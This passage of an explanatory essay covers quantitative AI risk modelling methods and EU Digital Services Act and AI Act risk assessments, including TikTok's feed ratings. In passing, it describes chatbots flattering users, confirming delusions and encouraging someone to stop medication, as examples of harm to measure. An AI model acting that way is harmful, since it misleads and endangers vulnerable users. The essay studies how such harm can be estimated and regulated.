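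Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a sensible start, because a company can't study a hazard it has never considered. But the probability of each social effect comes mostly from expert judgement, so two careful assessors could fill in the same workbook and get different report cards.

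### Putting a number on every step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make the opposite choice and estimate a few scenarios in detail. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI, and they developed their method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are realistic, common in past data or likely to change because of AI.
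2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose a test that shows how capable an AI model is at the relevant tasks.
5. Ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers had a model that could solve the test's problems up to a certain difficulty.
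6. Combine everything into a range of probable damage.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If a new AI model raises the number of attackers to 150 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises by $25 million, to $45 million a year.

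Murray and colleagues contrast this with a shorter formula that they attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

The shorter formula needs only three estimates, but it doesn't show which step of an attack would be easiest to block. It also doesn't suit unintended harms. For example, a user who falls ill after following a chatbot's mistaken advice hasn't misused the chatbot.

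#### Getting the estimates

In the fifth step, experts make their estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Asking for a range is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The work is slow because a single risk model can take each expert up to a month part-time, and few people know both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues have therefore also tried using a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. This is encouraging, but the estimates matched the other group's less closely, and nobody knows which group was right.

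In one check, the researchers secretly changed three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three changes. This suggests that reviewers can catch large mistakes in a field they know well, but the test involved only one person, and there are far more past cases to compare against in cybersecurity than for the psychological effects of chatbots.

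#### Combining ranges

Murray and colleagues combine the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. They turn each expert's answers into a curve showing which values the expert considers more or less probable. A computer picks one value at random from each curve, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times. If the damage exceeds $1 billion in 5% of the runs, the estimated probability of damage above $1 billion is 5%.

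The simulation avoids the exaggeration that comes from multiplying upper bounds. But its ranges describe experts' uncertainty about average values, so it leaves out the variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that it probably underestimates the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

Each run takes all its values from the same expert, which can affect the estimate substantially. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an optimist gives each a 1% chance of success while a pessimist gives each a 50% chance. The optimist's probability for the whole attack is 0.01% and the pessimist's is 25%, so the average is 12.5%. If the computer chose an expert separately for each step, the average would be only 6.5%, because half of the runs would combine one person's optimism with the other's pessimism.

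Murray and colleagues deal with dependence between steps mainly by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In the earlier example of users in crisis, this would mean asking what share of those who got a dangerous answer would act on it. That share is 29%, and 1.9% × 29% gives the correct 0.55%. When a cause such as an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modellers can add it to a Bayesian network.

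The model leaves out some dependencies. For instance, it treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. If both rise together, the true damage is higher than the model estimates.

### Updating a model from monitoring data

A risk estimate made before release becomes outdated as the system and its users change. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a model that continually revises its estimates while an AI system is in use. The model uses the system's inputs and outputs but has no access to its internal workings. It predicts the next interaction and compares the prediction with what happens.

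When the two differ, CENTRY updates its estimates of three hidden sources of risk: the system's data, its hardware and the AI model itself. It assumes that these change slowly and tracks rapid fluctuations in ordinary use separately, so one strange conversation has little effect on the ratings. Each source has a risk budget. If a rating gets too high, CENTRY can, for example, restrict the use of a dataset or change the model's settings.

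Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, but CENTRY can't observe harm directly. It sees the conversation in which a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medication, but not whether they end up in hospital. People therefore have to decide how to measure harm and how much is acceptable, and check the ratings against outside evidence. One of the paper's theorems shows why this matters:

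P(true risk over budget) ≤ P(rating over its limit) + P(true risk over budget although the rating is within its limit)

If CENTRY keeps the first probability on the right at 1% and the second is 4%, the true risk has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its budget. If the second is 60% instead, the guarantee is almost useless. To estimate the second probability, researchers would have to look for harm among users whose conversations seemed fine. People built a model in the first place because they lacked that evidence.

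CENTRY's other guarantees also depend on strong assumptions. One is that problems with the data, the hardware and the model leave distinguishable traces in the system's behaviour. The basic version does not represent the user's circumstances separately, although Banerjee and Raju say that modellers could add more sources of risk. That addition would be essential for a chatbot whose advice is safe for most people but dangerous for a few.

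Continual monitoring is probably best at detecting change. If an update makes a chatbot more flattering, its answers will differ from CENTRY's predictions. But if the chatbot has flattered people since its release, its answers may match those predictions, and CENTRY would have to identify the harm by comparison with earlier cases whose causes researchers had already established.

### From 100 million conversations to lasting harm

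A short chain shows what a model can do with one missing number. Assume that people have 100 million conversations a week with a chatbot, and that 1 in 1,300 has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, the rate found for Claude. That makes about 77,000 flagged conversations a week. If between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of these lead to lasting harm, such as a delusion that continues for months, the range is:

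100,000,000 × 1/1,300 × 1/10,000 ≈ 8 cases a week

100,000,000 × 1/1,300 × 1/100 ≈ 770 cases a week

A sensitivity analysis changes one number at a time to see how much the result depends on it. The rate of 1 in 1,300 is also uncertain, because the language model that rated the conversations makes mistakes. Suppose it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction:

| What varies | Cases a week | Highest divided by lowest |
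|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations flagged (1 in 2,600 to 1 in 650), with lasting harm fixed at 1 in 1,000 | 38 to 154 | 4 |
| Share of flagged conversations that lead to lasting harm (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100), with 1 in 1,300 flagged | 8 to 770 | 100 |
| Both | 4 to 1,540 | 400 |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last step. Even if researchers labeled another million conversations and knew the flagged share exactly, the estimate would still range from 8 to 770. They would learn far more by following the people who had these conversations.

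If they followed 1,000 such people for several months and found no lasting harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.3%, or about 230 cases a week instead of 770. With 10,000 people and no cases, the limit would be about 23 cases a week. If they did find cases, they would need to subtract the base rate among similar people who had no flagged conversations. They would also need to count each person's flagged conversations, because if people in long delusional episodes have 20 each, the 77,000 conversations involve far fewer than 77,000 people.

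Monte Carlo simulation can't replace this study, because the analyst first has to decide how probable each value between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 is. If all values in that range are equally likely, the average is about 390 cases a week. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, so that the true value is as likely to be below 1 in 1,000 as above it, the average is about 165. No data favour either assumption, so the difference between the two averages reflects only the analyst's choice.

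### Objections to risk models

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to discuss what is wrong with current AI risk models. Their paper partly criticizes the work of two of its own authors, Murray and Wisakanto.

Modellers can study only a fraction of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. In the painkiller example, the chatbot might also confuse two drugs with similar brand names. If this happened in another 0.3% of answers, the true rate of wrong doses would be twice the model's estimate. Engineers can add an allowance for causes they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

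Jackson and colleagues respond that a lower bound is still useful for some decisions. If a risk model shows that checking doses against a medical database would prevent more illness than adding a warning, a company can act on that without knowing the total risk. But a lower bound can't show that a chatbot is safe enough to release, because the risk could be much higher than the bound.

The workshop participants also worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy, because errors accumulate quickly over many steps. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. If the true chance is 80% per step, it succeeds only 11% of the time. An expert could easily confuse 80% with 90%, and the result would be wrong by a factor of about three.

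A more detailed risk model also has more relationships between quantities to get wrong. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Most current risk models assume that the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

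Murray and colleagues defend detailed models because a narrow question is easier to answer and shows where protection would help most. They concede that a model that splits an attack into specific methods will miss some of them, whereas an expert asked whether an attacker will get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several simpler models and comparing them. If the models disagree about total damage but agree on which protection is best, that may be enough to make a decision. They point to weather forecasting, where researchers combine models and give more weight to those with more predictive skill. AI risk modellers can't yet weight models this way, because they have no comparable record of successes and failures. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same few experts.

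The most serious objection to these risk models is that there is no record to check them against, so a model could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without anyone finding out. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them.

The modellers propose testing parts of a model. Randomised trials can measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, and Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such trials. They also note that a model that predicts ten times as much damage probably contains an error if actual losses don't rise. These checks can expose a bad estimate of a single step, but they can't show that the list of scenarios is complete or that the steps fit together correctly.

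### Why few models cover feeds or everyday harm

Most of this work concerns misuse and catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and some ways people could lose control of AI. Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for harmful manipulation, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks and make no claims about bias or effects on jobs.

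Cyberattacks suit the method because they have an attacker, a sequence of steps and a cost in dollars. A feed that worsens a teenager's mood has no attacker, and the harm may not occur at any particular post. A model would have to follow the teenager over time, with separate estimates for each week. Jackson and colleagues say that models with feedback over time are feasible but need many more estimates.

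Even a simple version can show how such harm might arise. Suppose that each week 1% of teenagers in a normal mood become depressed and 20% of depressed teenagers recover. In the long run, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, are depressed at any time. Now suppose that the feed shows depressed teenagers more distressing videos, which lowers their weekly chance of recovery to 10%. The share who are depressed eventually rises to about 9%, even though teenagers in a normal mood are no more likely to become depressed than before. A study that measured only the rate of new cases would therefore find no effect.

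These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by surveying the same teenagers every few weeks and randomly assigning some of them a feed with fewer distressing videos. Depression is common enough that researchers could check the model's predictions within a year or two, which nobody can do for a model of an AI catastrophe.

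## Risk assessments that the law requires

Detailed risk models of feeds are rare, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the companies behind the largest feeds to publish assessments of the risks of those feeds. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess the risks of some AI systems. Both laws let the companies choose most of the method.

### What companies have to estimate

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) notes that services are designated for their size and that designation does not imply wrongdoing. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of designated services, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). ChatGPT is a chatbot, but it counts as a very large search engine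 under the rules.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" every year, taking into account their severity and probability. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the duty goes beyond removing illegal content. Companies must also assess the risks that the design of their services creates for fundamental rights, public debate and public health, and consider how their recommenders affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Outside auditors check whether they have complied.

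The DSA also gives researchers a legal right to request data, including data that isn't public, to study systemic risks. Belli points out that companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like, as Twitter did in 2023 when it ended free access for academics. With a platform's own records, researchers could measure what real teenagers see instead of relying on simulated ones.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Act bans some AI systems, regulates "high-risk" ones and leaves most others unregulated, and which rules apply can depend on the probability of harm. For example, a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities is illegal if it causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. A system used in a listed sensitive area, such as the courts, counts as high-risk unless its provider concludes that it poses no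 significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the Commission's documents, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have additional duties. The Act's code of practice calls on them to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. One provider could ask a few experts to rate a risk while another simulates the whole chain of events leading to harm, and both could say they had followed the code.

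### How TikTok rated its feed

Companies were still publishing their 2026 DSA reports at the start of December, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. TikTok's report from 2025 is a useful example of how a platform scores the harm its recommender might do. Isola (2026) examines it in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

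In the report, TikTok accepts that its feed may narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos may harm their wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. It calls this "Concentrated Content" and puts it in a category named Online Engagement Risks. The category also includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and, for minors, dangerous challenges. The whole category gets one set of ratings:

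| What TikTok rated | Rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

The meaning of "Likely" is unclear here. ECNL (2026), a non-profit that reviewed the first three rounds of DSA reports, found that companies don't state the thresholds or metrics behind such ratings. TikTok's rating could mean that a typical teenager will probably come to harm within a year, or only that at least one of its millions of users will.

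A single rating for several harms makes this worse. Suppose a feed makes 20% of users lose some sleep and aggravates an eating disorder in 0.1%. The probability rating "Likely" would fit the lost sleep and the severity rating "Medium-High" might fit the eating disorders, but neither harm would fit both. TikTok also gives minors and adults the same ratings, although it describes their risks separately.

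TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem if repeated. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. It supports the lower rating after safeguards by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that the software deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removals can't show whether the software works. If a 15-year-old's feed contains 100 videos about sadness in a week and two of them break the rules, TikTok can remove both and the teenager will still see the other 98.

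TikTok gives little information about how often similar videos follow one another, whether they become more extreme, or whether such sequences keep people on the app longer. It also measures its wellbeing tools by how many people use them, not by their effects. A randomised experiment would be more informative. TikTok could switch the software off for a random group of adults who agree to take part, then compare them with the other participants on how many similar videos they see in a row and how they feel a month later.

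Meta divided its risks more finely, scoring 122 of them before and after safeguards in its first report, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*. This avoids giving very different harms a single rating, but the separate scores are no more reliable than a single rating if the evidence behind them is just as weak.

### What auditors and researchers found

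Researchers have criticised other platforms for the same lack of evidence about safeguards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a research centre, notes that YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children. YouTube cited screen-time limits and similar tools, but KGI found no description of whether these tools reduce the risk.

Companies sometimes know more than they publish, so a missing estimate in a DSA report doesn't mean that the company has no data. In *Measuring Risk*, KGI compared the EU assessments of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits and found significant gaps between how the companies described their safeguards and how well those safeguards had worked. *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for Snap and YouTube.

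*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examines how the reports published in November 2025 cover risks to elections and public debate. The groups found no substantial progress since the first round. The reports gave no baseline figures, no amplification rates (how much extra exposure a recommender gives a post) and no comparison with what would have happened under another design.

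Auditors can reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists its auditor's recommendations about the company's risk assessments and the transparency of its recommenders. But an audit tests whether a company has met its legal duties, and a company could pass without anyone measuring how many users come to harm.

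The 2026 reports cover more risks from AI. Google has added the risks of people turning to AI when they are thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. That figure counts videos rather than views, and Scott and Jahangir say it is unclear whether it includes all the AI-generated videos.

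National regulators and the Commission work together in the European Board for Digital Services, which published its second overview, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), in July. A critique of the first overview, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), argues that the Board should examine the companies' claims critically and use independent research. If the Board only compiles what companies write, any gaps in their evidence will carry over into the overview.

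### The Commission's findings on addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. TikTok called the preliminary findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

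In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). Its latest finding on TikTok, from 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission says this repetition can damage mental health, especially in minors and vulnerable adults, and faults TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards. TikTok also rejected this finding, calling it "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

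All of these findings are preliminary, and none includes a published estimate of how many people TikTok or Meta has harmed. The Commission doesn't need one to conclude that a company assessed its risks badly. Its criticism of the missing indicators is strong because TikTok can easily count how often people open the app at night. Turning that count into a probability of harm is harder, since some teenagers open TikTok because they already can't sleep.

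### Risk hacking

Choosing a convenient event is one form of the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. A provider can also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero, which makes the assessed risk zero however severe the harm would be. Gasiola and colleagues wrote about the AI Act, but the DSA also leaves the assessment to the company.

Their remedy is to require estimates under several interpretations. Suppose a provider follows users of a companion app for a month and none has a mental health crisis:

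| Users followed | Observed frequency | Estimate from a uniform prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.33% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

If the law accepted the observed frequency alone, a larger study could only leave the reported figure at zero or raise it. If the provider also had to publish the monthly upper bound, a larger study could cut that bound from 1% to 0.01%, which would give the provider a reason to collect more data. The provider might also have to publish an annual bound, which would be about 11% for the smaller study if the monthly rate stayed constant.

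Under this remedy, a provider that studies only healthy adults can publish all of these figures and still miss harm to the users most at risk. Regulators would also have to decide which figure counts, and Gasiola and colleagues say no single interpretation suits every case.

Belli objects to letting AI companies choose the method and define the harmful behaviour. In EU food law, by contrast, legislation defines what "safe" means, and public authorities take their own samples. Applying this approach to AI would make risk hacking much harder, but it requires an agreed limit. Regulators can set a maximum level for a toxin in milk, but nobody has agreed on how often a chatbot may confirm a delusion.

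### Why companies publish so few numbers

Companies have reasonable objections to publishing detailed estimates. Measuring a probability may require analysing billions of records, running simulations and tracing effects long after someone has used the product. Gasiola and colleagues note that the expense is especially hard for smaller companies to absorb. Some harms are also so rare, or so far in the future, that there are no cases to count yet. Expense is a weaker objection for the largest platforms, which already keep detailed usage records and run experiments on their feeds.

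The assessments also carry a legal risk for companies. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA "rely on self-incrimination", because a company must explain why its platform is dangerous and the Commission then decides whether it has done enough. The firm says one would expect the law or official guidance to set out the risks clearly. The worry about self-incrimination has some basis, since the Commission used TikTok's own risk reports and internal data in its February findings.

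Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of global turnover. The Commission has fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the act over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would allow a fine of about $11 billion. A company gives regulators and claimants much more to use against it by writing "we estimate that our feed causes compulsive use in 1% of minors" than by writing "Likely".

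But vague reports are also legally risky, because the Commission criticised TikTok partly for what it left out. KGI wants consistent definitions and measures across assessments. If every platform had to publish the same figures, such as the share of minors who use it after midnight, a candid company would no longer stand out.

### Can harm to a right be quantified?

Both laws cover fundamental rights as well as health, and some legal scholars object that violations of rights can't be quantified. If a company secretly monitors someone's messages, the harm may be a loss of control or a fear of speaking freely, with no injury or financial loss to measure. People also differ in how much this matters to them. Money is a poor measure of freedom of expression or democracy, and the Commission stated in 2021 that it could not quantify the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights in monetary terms.

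Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already make such judgements. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Courts also assess how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate. They can rank harms without setting an amount of money, for example by deciding that protecting personal data outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. Over many cases, such decisions could reveal a rough order of severity, which regulators could turn into a scale from low to very high.

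This is a good answer to the claim that rights and risk assessment are incompatible. But the order may change with the facts of each case, and a scale needs clearly defined levels, which TikTok's "Medium-High" seems to lack. A ranking also doesn't show how many small harms equal a large one. It can place wrongful imprisonment above a minor leak of personal data without settling whether the imprisonment is worse than a million such leaks.

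The objection mainly concerns severity. A platform can often estimate how many people's data it has leaked, or how many lawful posts it has wrongly removed, without deciding how severe each violation is. Estimating the probability that a recommender weakens democracy is much harder, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as weakening it and then separate the recommender's effect from everything else that happens in an election.
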